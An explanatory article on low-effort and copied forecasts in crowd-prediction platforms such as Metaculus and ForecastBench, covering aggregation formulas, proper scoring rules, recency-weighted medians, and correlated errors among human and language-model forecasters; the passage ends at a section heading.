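# Low-effort forecasts in crowd predictions: how to discount them, and whether the methods work for AI milestones

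## How platforms combine and score forecasts

A forecasting platform is a website that asks many people how likely a future event is, combines their probabilities into one number, called the crowd forecast, and scores each person once the outcome is known. Forecasters put in very different amounts of work. One may have spent an evening on the question, while another copied the number already on the screen, or made a forecast two years ago and never updated it. The effect of these low-effort forecasts on the crowd forecast depends on the formula that combines the probabilities, and whether people put in more effort depends partly on what the scores reward.

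Metaculus, a forecasting platform that Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin started in 2015, lists artificial intelligence among its main subjects. The revised text of *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) reports that more than ten thousand questions had been submitted to Metaculus by 2025, and that the platform had evaluated over half of them.

### Questions and resolution

Anyone can open an account and make a forecast. On a binary question, whose answer is Yes or No, the forecaster enters a probability, such as 10% on whether the United States and China will go to war before 2035, an example from Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. Other questions offer a list of mutually exclusive options, or ask for a quantity or a date. On a date question, such as when humans will first land on Mars, the forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability curve over the possible dates.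 A forecast stands until the question closes, unless the forecaster revises or withdraws it or it lapses.

Every question has written criteria, and its resolution is the official decision on how it turned out. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that only administrators resolve questions on that platform. Two of the possible resolutions produce no scores. A question resolves as Ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, as happened with one about whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, which set a threshold of 100 soldiers. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the question is unclear, as with one about when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, which never clearly defined "ignition".

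### Prediction polls and prediction markets

Metaculus runs prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and the platform combines them with a formula. In a prediction market, people trade contracts instead. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to profit by buying at 70 cents. Buying pushes the price up, and the price serves as the crowd forecast.

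The difference matters for low-effort forecasts because a trader who agrees with the market price has no reason to trade, and so doesn't affect it. A poll forecaster who agrees with the displayed number can still enter it, and the formula then counts one more person.

Whether markets or polls are more accurate depends on how the poll forecasts are combined. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave less weight to older forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and recalibrated the result (adjusted it for systematic over- or underconfidence).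 The polls' advantage was largest in the early stages of long questions. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, later cited this experiment as evidence that platforms like hers can outperform markets. The experiment supports her claim, but only for polls processed this way.

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compares the two kinds of platform on 64 binary questions that ran on both Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market. Metaculus had the lower average error on 48 of them. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the writer worked for Metaculus, did not choose the questions at random, and used only questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions.

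### Three ways to average five forecasts

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%.

The mean is their sum divided by five, or 29%. The median is the middle value once they stand in order, here 20%. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. Odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The five odds are about 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.429 and 4. Multiply them, take the fifth root, and the result is odds of about 0.302. Dividing 0.302 by 1.302 turns that back into a probability of 23%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, and some writers call the method the mean of log-odds.)

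The same set of opinions therefore gives a median of 20%, a geometric mean of odds of 23% and a mean of 29%. If the most sceptical person moves from 5% to 0.1%, the median doesn't change and the mean falls only to 28%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 12%, because that person's odds have shrunk by a factor of about 50. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptic knows something, but it is a serious weakness if they dragged a slider to the end of its range without thinking.

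*Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, a set of teaching notes, favors the median because extreme entries can't move it far. The drawback is that the median uses only the middle values and loses some of the information in the rest. On real questions the choice seems to matter less than the example suggests. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* applies the unweighted methods to 899 Metaculus questions and reports average Brier scores (an error measure, lower is better) of 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Forecasting 36% on every question would have scored 0.230. All three methods capture most of the available gain, and with gaps of only 0.004 between them, their order could easily change on another set of questions.

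### The Community Prediction

Metaculus calls its own crowd forecast the Community Prediction. For a binary question it is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and Metaculus computes it as follows:

1. Keep only the latest forecast of each person whose forecast still stands.
2. Number these forecasts from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is n = 1.
3. Give the n-th forecast the weight e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
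4. Sort the forecasts by probability and add up their weights from the lowest forecast upwards. The forecast at which the running total passes half of all the weight is the weighted median.

With five people the weights look like this:

| Position | Weight e^√n | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 2.72 | 9% |
| 2 | 4.11 | 14% |
| 3 | 5.65 | 19% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 25% |
| 5 (newest) | 9.36 | 32% |

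If the same five forecasts arrived in rising order, from 5% to 80%, the three lowest would together hold 43% of the weight. The running total would pass half at the fourth, so the weighted median would be 30%. If they arrived in falling order, the two newest, 5% and 10%, would together hold 57% of the weight, and the weighted median would be 10%. The plain median is 20% in both cases.

The tilt towards recent entries is stronger in larger crowds. Among 100 forecasts, the newest 12 hold about half the weight, and the oldest 50 together hold less than 4%. Roughly √N out of N people (10 out of 100) can therefore move the combined forecast considerably by forecasting or updating, even if they aren't the best informed. Reaffirming an old forecast enters the same value again, so it counts as the newest. Because the weights depend only on the order of entry, a copy of the displayed number gets the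 same weight as an equally recent forecast based on a day's research.

The median rule applies only to binary questions. According to Metaculus's analysis of the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, a contest for forecasting bots, multiple-choice questions by default use medians rescaled to add up to 100%, and numeric questions use the average of everyone's probability curves. In both cases, the Community Prediction also gives more weight to recent forecasts. Many questions about AI ask for a date, and date questions share the numeric interface and presumably the same rule. An average of curves protects less against outliers than a median of single numbers, because someone who puts all their probability after 2100 adds probability there in proportion to their weight, whatever the others forecast. By default, all these aggregates exclude bots' forecasts.

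### Brier scores, log scores and honest reporting

Once a question resolves, the platform can measure how good each forecast was. *Kairosis* (2024) traces the two standard measures to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's original version sums over both outcomes, which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies are not always comparable at sight.)

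The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 after a Yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 after a No. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. Date and numeric questions use the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value instead of a probability. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more than the Brier score does. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus keeps binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so a binary forecast can't score minus infinity.

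Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Not every sensible-looking score has this property. Imagine a naive rule that pays people the probability they gave to the true outcome. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely, and who considers reporting something else, would face these averages:

| Report | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Metaculus Baseline score (higher is better) |
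|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.170 | +24 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.160 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.170 | +21 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.196 | −34 |

Under the naive rule, a forecaster who believes 80% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. Under the Brier score and the Baseline score, a rescaled log score, the best report is 80%. With the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting one's true belief is best whatever that belief is. If the belief is q and the report is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q.

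*Kairosis* notes that the guarantee fails when rewards are not proportional to the score, for example when the whole prize goes to the winner. Somebody who gains only by finishing first has a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts. Even when the guarantee holds, it secures only honesty, so a person who has done no research and sincerely thinks the crowd is probably right will do best, in expectation, by entering the crowd's number.

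### Metaculus's two main scores

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. It rescales the log score so that a 50% forecast on a binary question scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The formula for binary questions is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the true outcome, so an 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't.

The Peer score is how far a forecaster's log score is above or below the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100. Suppose Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the answer is Yes. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.61. Bailey and Cedar average −1.06, so Alex is ahead by 0.84 and gets a Peer score of +84. Bailey gets +41 and Cedar −124. Apart from rounding, the Peer scores on a question always add up to zero at any one moment.

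Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time the question was scheduled to stay open. For example, on a five-day question that resolves Yes, a forecaster might make no prediction on the first day, predict 40% on the second and 70% on the third, do nothing on the fourth, and predict 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The fourth day counts because the 70% forecast still applied.

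When a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zeros in the average, so even a correct forecaster can get a small score. The zeros prevent forecasters from exploiting questions with deadlines. For example, "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. Without the zeros, forecasters could raise their scores by predicting nearly 100% at first, when the question could end early only with a Yes, and lowering their forecasts later.

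The Community Prediction has a positive Peer score on average because it is less noisy than most of the forecasters in it and updates more often. Metaculus acknowledges that anyone can therefore earn a decent score by copying it for the whole question, so many of its tournament questions hide the crowd forecast for a period after opening.

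## What counts as a low-effort forecast

A low-effort forecast is one made with little or no work on the question. The obvious example is copying the Community Prediction, whether by hand or with a program. Entering a default or forgetting about a forecast also counts. Some of these forecasts look the same in the data as carefully researched ones.

### Copies, defaults and old entries

A forecaster who sees 37% on the screen may copy it exactly, or may adjust it slightly on a hunch and enter 35% or 40%.

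The adjustment may reflect something the forecaster knows, but it can also make a good number worse. The best measurement of this comes from language models. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, asks models for the probabilities of future events. Half of its questions come from platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, and some models answer these twice, once with the platform's recent number in the prompt and once without. (Writers on ForecastBench call this number the market price, even when it comes from a poll.) *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post with published code, compares the results on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the models' skill on these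 questions therefore came from the price, and on balance their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse.

A default is a number that a forecaster can give without thinking about the particular question. The most common default is 50%, which ForecastBench fills in when a model's forecast is missing. Round numbers are a weaker sign of low effort, because someone who has read everything available may still have no reason to choose 33% over 35%.

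A neglected forecast may have taken a lot of work when it was new. Suppose a forecaster spent an evening researching a treaty negotiation, entered a 70% chance of a treaty, and didn't return after the talks collapsed. The entry is now far from the crowd forecast, so a search for forecasts copied from the crowd would miss it. It also looks the same as the forecast of somebody who checks the news every morning and still believes 70%, unless that person reaffirms the forecast.

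Finally, a low-effort forecast can be an automated copy of a market price. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 led all the language models on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer ones, because it had mostly repeated the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and typically differed from them by half a percentage point. The prices were about ten days old, and current ones would have been more accurate.

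### Effort, accuracy and information

GPT-4.5 had an excellent score but added almost no information that the market didn't already have. To describe such cases, we need to distinguish effort, accuracy and information. Effort is the work that went into a forecast. Accuracy is how close a forecaster's probabilities come to the outcomes, measured by a Brier or log score. Information here means what we learn about the outcome from someone's forecast when we already know the displayed crowd forecast.

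The last definition can be made exact. If c is the displayed crowd forecast and f is the person's forecast, then f carries information when the chance of the event given both differs from its chance given c alone. In the opposite case, economists who study forecasting say that c "encompasses" f, meaning that taking f into account doesn't improve on c. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by testing when they improve on an outside forecast. It gives them only the question, with no search tools, so that good search results aren't mistaken for good judgment.

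The definition has some odd consequences, which are easiest to see in an example. The Metaculus Journal describes a forecaster who sees a crowd forecast of about 90%, thinks it much too high, and enters 5%. The forecast is probably bad, but it may point in the right direction. To put numbers on this, imagine 100 questions on which the crowd says 90%, and suppose that 90 of the events do happen. Dana agrees with the crowd on 80 of the questions and enters 90%. On the other 20 she objects and enters 5%. Of the 20 events she objected to, 12 happen (60%). Of the 80 she agreed on, 78 happen (97.5%). The average Brier scores come out as follows:

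| Forecast | 20 questions where Dana objects | 80 questions where she agrees | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd (always 90%) | 0.330 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Dana (5% or 90%) | 0.543 | 0.030 | 0.133 |
| Crowd adjusted for Dana's view (60% or 97.5%) | 0.240 | 0.024 | 0.068 |

Dana is clearly less accurate than the crowd, but anyone who knows her habits can use her forecasts to improve on the crowd by a quarter. Her forecasts help because the crowd is wrong more often when she objects. It doesn't matter for this purpose that 5% is far too extreme.

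A copier who enters 90% on all 100 questions gets a Brier score of 0.090, much better than Dana's, but the copier's 90% gives us no new information.

Someone who researches for hours and lands on the median adds information that a copier doesn't, because the researcher might have disagreed. On the 80 questions where Dana agreed with the crowd, the events happened 97.5% of the time rather than 90%, because Dana would have objected to many of the doubtful ones. So a researcher's 90% can justify more confidence than a copier's 90%, provided we know which is which.

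The remaining case is a bot that takes little human work per question but finds something the crowd has missed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes such a system, which uses language models to search for news. On a set of questions from liquid prediction markets, its average Brier score was 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. It would rank below the market on a leaderboard, and readers might dismiss it. But combining its forecasts with the market price gave a better score than either alone, so the forecasts must have contained some information that the price didn't reflect. One reason for caution is that most of the tests used questions that had already resolved, and the system's developers found that 1.65% of its search results leaked later news, which would look just like information missing from the market price.

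Measuring information directly requires many resolved questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from Vaticinus Research, a group that also develops forecasting systems, fits one model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecasts, then takes the difference in their average log scores. Because an extra variable always appears to help a little, it subtracts the gain expected from chance. For Dana's 100 questions, the difference before this correction is about 0.10. It is about 0.001 for frontier language models on ForecastBench and about 0.09 for superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier tournaments), though the superforecaster figure is based on a single round of questions from July 2024.

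We can say with some confidence that a large group adds little information, but the method is much less useful for judging individual forecasters. When the preprint splits each model's questions into random halves, the rankings by Brier score in the two halves agree well (a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but the rankings by added information hardly agree (0.09).

### Why a copy looks like honest agreement

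When someone enters exactly the displayed median, the probability that they copied it depends on how many people copy and how often careful forecasters reach the median on their own. The platform can't determine either from the submitted number.

If 40 of 100 forecasters copy the median and 10% of the other 60 reach the same number independently, 40 of the 46 forecasts that match the median are copies (87%). If only 10 forecasters copy and 10% of the other 90 match independently, 10 of the 19 matches are copies (53%). On a question where the answer is almost certainly No, half of the careful forecasters might enter 1% without looking at anyone else's forecast. With 10 copies and 45 independent matches, only 18% of the matches are copies.

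Careful forecasts can also look low-effort, because a careful forecaster often should move towards the crowd. Suppose Erin does hours of research, arrives at 40%, and then sees that the crowd says 20%. If her typical error is three times as large as the crowd's, and the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives her own estimate a weight of one tenth. She should therefore enter 22%, which someone who did no research might also enter by slightly adjusting the displayed number.

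If Erin has read the same articles as everyone else, her errors will be correlated with the crowd's. Once the correlation reaches one third, the best weight on her own view is zero. Her 40% was then the crowd's opinion plus noise, and her best forecast is an exact copy of the crowd's. The superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw the market prices, and Dominus quotes one of their explanations: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecaster could write that as a sound conclusion after a lot of reading or as a way to finish quickly.

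Deferring can be sensible for each person and still bad for the group, because when Erin enters 22%, the group doesn't learn that she independently thought 40%. *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* studies a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each participant either looks for private information about a yes-or-no outcome or takes the majority view of a few randomly chosen others. When participants pursue their own accuracy, nearly everyone can end up giving the same answer, which may be wrong. The model has only two possible answers and no displayed median, so it shows that individual and group accuracy can conflict but provides little evidence of how large the conflict is on a real platform.

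A group's forecasts, taken together, might reveal low effort that individual forecasts can't. *Experts' earning forecasts* tests this on stock analysts' predictions of company earnings. The analysts disagreed with one another much less than they erred, and the paper argues that only copying can explain this, because if the information was too ambiguous to permit an accurate forecast, independent analysts should have disagreed about as much as they erred.

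When forecasts are close together but far from the outcome, they share an error. This suggests that forecasters copied one another, but doesn't establish it. If every analyst relies on the same optimistic statement from a company's management, their forecasts will all be close together and too high, even if no one copies. On a forecasting platform, where most people read the same news, shared information is always a possible explanation.

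### How common copying is

The most direct evidence about people comes from an analysis of 626 resolved binary questions on Metaculus, all with horizons of less than a year. It mainly examined whether more forecasters make the Community Prediction more accurate, but also tested the complaint that later forecasters herd around the existing median.

If they do, the forecasts should bunch together as more people arrive. One measure of this is the interquartile range, the distance between the forecast a quarter of the way up the ordered list and the one three quarters of the way up. It averaged 22 percentage points with four forecasters and 21 with eight, sixteen and thirty-two. The median also kept moving, by an average of 9 points as the crowd grew from four to eight people and 7 points as it grew from sixteen to thirty-two. Neither result suggests that the crowd was settling on its early answer.

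This is decent evidence against herding that increases over time, but much weaker evidence against copying in general, because a constant share of copiers would also leave the range constant. If 30% of forecasters copy the median exactly, the quartiles of all forecasts fall at about the 36th and 64th percentiles of the independent ones. When the independent forecasts are spread evenly, this shrinks the interquartile range by over 40%, but the reduction is the same with eight forecasters as with thirty-two, so nobody could detect it from the trend alone.

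The accuracy results are also inconclusive. The Brier score was about 0.012 lower for each doubling of the number of forecasters, but the confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a deterioration of 0.002. Most of the benefit seemed to come from the first ten or so people. That pattern would appear if later forecasters were copying, but also if the questions were easy enough for ten people to answer.

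In the discussion under the analysis, a reader who had looked at the distribution of forecasts reported that people strongly favor multiples of 5 and also favor the median. These two habits are easy to confuse, because when the median is 20%, anyone who rounds to the nearest 5% may land on it by accident. The reader therefore looked at questions where the median was not a multiple of 5, and still found too many forecasts at the median.

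That is probably the best sign of human copying in this material, but it's a modest one. The comment gives no percentage. Metaculus at that time accepted only whole percentages between 1% and 99%, so forecasts must often have matched by chance. If honest forecasts are spread evenly over 20 neighboring values, for example, 5% of them will match any given one of those values. A weighted median is also always somebody's own forecast, so at least one forecast will match it without any copying. A proper test would compare each forecast with the number on the screen when the forecaster entered it, which would require individual records that the public data didn't include.

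An exploratory plot in the Metaculus Journal suggests that people enter numbers closer to the Community Prediction as they gain experience. They may be learning to copy it, or they may be getting better at forecasting and so agreeing more often with an accurate crowd.

The data on automated forecasters are richer but no easier to interpret. Dominus counts a forecast as a near-copy if it falls within half a percentage point of the market price, which is also the typical gap between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the price. Among the top 30 entries on ForecastBench, several anonymous systems exceed 40% near-copies, and one reaches 67%. But on half of the market questions, the price is within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree to within half a point. The systems' developers also haven't published their prompts. Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble market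 prices, which is all the data show.

### Bots: little human work, good scores

A forecast that took its owner no work can be good even when it isn't copied. Metaculus offers a template bot that takes less than an hour to set up and then reads the news and forecasts without human work. For much of 2025, bots this simple often finished in the top five of Metaculus's bot tournaments. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, a bot that Metaculus itself ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd out of 1,130. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, so it beat nearly all the casual participants but placed in the lower half of the committed ones.

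Spending longer on a bot doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Among 39 bot makers who answered a survey about the fall 2025 tournament, development time had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.08), and the ten best bots had taken anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months. Some work did matter, since most of the bots that won nothing were among those with the least development time, and every respondent who reported over 80 hours won prize money.

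In May 2026 Metaculus reported that its Pros, a team of top human forecasters, had beaten the best bots in every comparison, but that summary was soon out of date. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team had trailed the Pros by 20 points per question, on a scale like the Peer score's. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus reports, it trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions (confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the difference could easily be chance. The bots couldn't have copied the Pros, because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

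ForecastBench supports the same conclusion with more uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or rework market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasting services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. According to Dominus, three quarters of the leaderboard's entries score no better than a program that submits the price it was given.

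Forecasts made with little human effort are therefore quite often accurate, but neither accuracy nor effort is enough to tell how much a bot would add to a crowd. Bots also tend to make the same mistakes. Across 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, even though different companies built them. Three such forecasts are worth much less than three independent ones. In the spring 2026 tournament, combining anywhere from two to ten of the best bots gave similar results, while Metaculus found that teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

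## What copied forecasts do to the crowd forecast

Copied forecasts can keep the crowd forecast from fully reflecting news. If 70 people have researched a question and their average forecast is 30%, another 30 people can enter 30% without changing the average. But if news arrives and only the researchers update, the copies hold the average closer to 30%. Copies also make a crowd look larger than it is, which can mislead anyone who takes agreement among 100 people as strong evidence.

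### Why copies slow the crowd forecast down

Suppose the news leads all 70 researchers to raise their forecasts to around 60%. The mean of all 100 forecasts rises only to 51%, because the 30 old copies are still at 30%. The geometric mean of odds gives about the same result.

At first, the median responds more slowly than the mean. When only ten researchers have updated, the mean has risen by 3 points, but the plain median is still 30% because the forecasts in the middle are all identical. If the remaining researchers are evenly split above and below 30%, the median doesn't move until more than 30 have updated. But once all 70 have updated, the median is closer to their view than the mean is. If their new forecasts range evenly from 50% to 70%, the median of all 100 forecasts is 56%.

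Copied forecasts leave the crowd average unchanged only if it is the same kind of average that people copied. In the earlier example of five forecasts with a median of 20% and a mean of 29%, adding five copies of the median leaves the median at 20% but lowers the mean to 24.5%. So if a platform displays a median, anyone who downloads its forecasts and averages them another way will get a result that the copies have shifted.

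How long the delay lasts depends on how often copiers update their forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that copying would do little harm if copiers updated often, but that people lazy enough to copy the crowd on many questions don't update much either. The paper presents this as the judgment of experienced forecasters and gives no data, but it seems likely enough for people who copy by hand. A program can copy the new crowd forecast every hour, and the harm it does depends on the aggregation formula.

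### A dozen copies in a recency-weighted median

Metaculus's formula for binary questions gives the nth oldest forecast a weight of e^√n, so copied forecasts strongly affect the crowd forecast when they are new and have almost no effect once they are old. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts hold 49.8% of the total weight, and the newest 13 hold 52.7%.

Suppose the newest 12 of 100 forecasts all copy a displayed median of 40%. The other 88 are spread evenly from 20% to 60%, with no relationship between a forecast's age and its value. News then convinces some of those 88 forecasters, one after another, that the event is 80% likely. Each update becomes the newest forecast and moves the copies one place down the list.

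The people who haven't updated still balance each other around 40%, so the median leaves 40% only when the updates together outweigh the copies. That happens at the eighth update, when the updates have a total weight of 148,600 and the copies 133,400, compared with 133,200 and 140,700 after seven. If the newest 12 forecasts had been independent and spread like the rest, the median would have started to move with the first update.

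| Informed updates to 80% | Median without copies | Median with 12 fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 45% | 40% |
| 8 | 52% | 42% |
| 10 | 55% | 50% |
| 12 | 60% | 60% |
| 13 | 80% | 80% |

The copies hold the median almost still for eight updates, but they hardly matter after twelve. The thirteenth update makes the median jump to 80% in either case, because the newest 13 forecasts have more than half the weight whatever the other forecasts are. An unweighted median with 12 copies at 40% would not begin to move until the thirteenth update, so the recency weights shorten the delay considerably. Eight updates may arrive within an hour of the news on a busy question, but may take months on a question about an event decades away.

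The delay can last much longer if the copiers keep copying. Twelve people who re-enter the displayed number after every update always have the 12 newest forecasts, which carry 49.8% of the weight. The median then stays at 40% unless at least 66 of the other 88 people are on the same side of it. Only a coordinated group or somebody with many accounts could do this on purpose, and the default exclusion of bots removes the easiest way to do it openly. But ordinary forecasters can also refresh old numbers without checking the news, by pressing a button in the Metaculus question feed that reaffirms a forecast.

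### What changes when one forecaster is removed

An exploratory study in the Metaculus Journal, by a Metaculus employee, measured how much individuals affect the Community Prediction. For each person on each question, it recomputed the Community Prediction without that person's forecasts (the leave-one-out method). The person's contribution is the difference in Brier score between the recomputed and actual predictions.

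More than 90% of contributions changed the Brier score by no more than 2%. Contributions were smaller on questions with many forecasters, but even among more than 100 forecasters, a single person sometimes improved or worsened the score by 5 to 10%.

The average contribution slightly improved the crowd forecast even though the average user slightly worsened it. This can happen when some people forecast far more often than others. Suppose one person improves the Brier score by 0.001 on each of 200 questions, and nine others each forecast once and worsen it by 0.002. The average effect of the 209 contributions is an improvement, but averaging each person's effect first and then taking the mean across the ten people gives a deterioration. In the study, people who had forecast on at least 100 questions were helpful on average, though only by small amounts. Experience may have made them more helpful,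 but people whose forecasts help less may also give up sooner, and the study didn't try to separate the two explanations.

People with better Brier scores tended to improve the crowd forecast more, with many exceptions in both directions. Among people with an average Brier score of about 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, roughly as many helped the crowd as harmed it. Someone with a good score can also make the crowd forecast worse. If the crowd says 97%, one person says 90% and the event happens, that person scores well but has probably made the crowd forecast less accurate.

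The study's writer was most surprised that entering exactly the displayed median sometimes changed the score by more than 10%. The writer explained that an extra forecast at the median makes the median harder to move, as in the example with 12 copies. This can improve accuracy if the next few forecasters overreact to a rumor, because the median will move less toward their forecasts.

Leave-one-out also understates the effect of copiers as a group. In the example, the median after eight informed updates is 42%. Removing any one of the 12 copies raises it only to 44%, so a platform that examined its forecasters one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered much. Removing all 12 raises it to 53%, which means that together they were holding the crowd forecast about 10 points too low. The study included no statistical tests and measured only individual effects, so it doesn't show how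 large the combined effect of copying on Metaculus has been.

### How many independent forecasts a crowd is worth

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. If one person is 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, their average is right. When everyone makes the same error, the average of a thousand forecasts is no more accurate than a single forecast.

The effective number of independent forecasts puts a figure on this. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one person's error. For m fully independent forecasters, it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives

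m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.1, m is 100/10.9, or about 9.

| Number of forecasters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

m never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the crowd gets. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, the first ten people are equivalent to about five independent forecasters, and the next 990 together add fewer than five more.

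Forecasters who read the same news can also make correlated errors without copying each other. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on correcting for shared information, notes that the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. Copying increases the correlation by an amount that depends on when the copiers arrive.

Suppose again that there are 100 forecasters, of whom 60 work independently and 40 copy, on a platform that displays a simple mean. If the 40 arrive last and copy the average of the other 60, the final average is as accurate as 60 independent forecasts, and the only loss is the research the copiers could have done. If they arrive when only five people have forecast and copy the average of those five, the first five people's views get 45% of the total weight, and the final average is only as accurate as about 22 independent forecasts. If all 40 copy the very first forecast,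 that one person's error gets 41% of the weight, and the final average is less accurate than 6 independent forecasts. The question page would show 100 forecasters in all three cases. When people's errors are independent but their weights differ, the effective number of forecasts is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

### A thousand agents from one model

Language models in a crowd can make very highly correlated errors without copying each other. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, simulated markets in which ten agents, all running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, traded on questions with two possible answers. The agents saw the current price, took turns in random order, and bet when their confidence in an answer exceeded its price. The errors of any two agents had an average correlation of 0.70, so by the formula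 ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The markets chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, and a single agent on its own did so 70.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

Adding agents didn't improve accuracy, which stayed between 66% and 70% with anywhere from 5 to 40 agents. The effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The paper concludes that 1,000 such agents would be worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. That figure comes from extending the formula far beyond the 40 agents in the largest market, which is reasonable because the results had already levelled off.

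The agents' errors were correlated even when Begin and colleagues ran them separately, with no market price to follow. Two copies of the same model had an error correlation of 0.68 on average across four model families. Agents from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Much of the similarity seems to come from a late stage of training that teaches a model to prefer some answers over others. In one pair of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in this stage, the correlation was 0.56 before it and 0.80 after. Giving the agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear change in accuracy.

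The 1.4 can't be applied directly to forecasting platforms, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions rather than predictions of future events. Models trained on similar text may share these misconceptions more than they share views about next year's elections. Most of the models were also small by 2026 standards.

Some of the 0.70 correlation in errors probably arises because some questions are harder than others. Suppose everyone has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. Even if people answer separately, their errors across all the questions will have a correlation of about 0.3. Differences in difficulty would affect a human crowd as well, but the paper has no human crowd for comparison.

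Still, high correlations also appear with larger models and real forecasting questions. The correlation between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on such questions was 0.77, which would make the three together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

### Why shared information spoils extremizing

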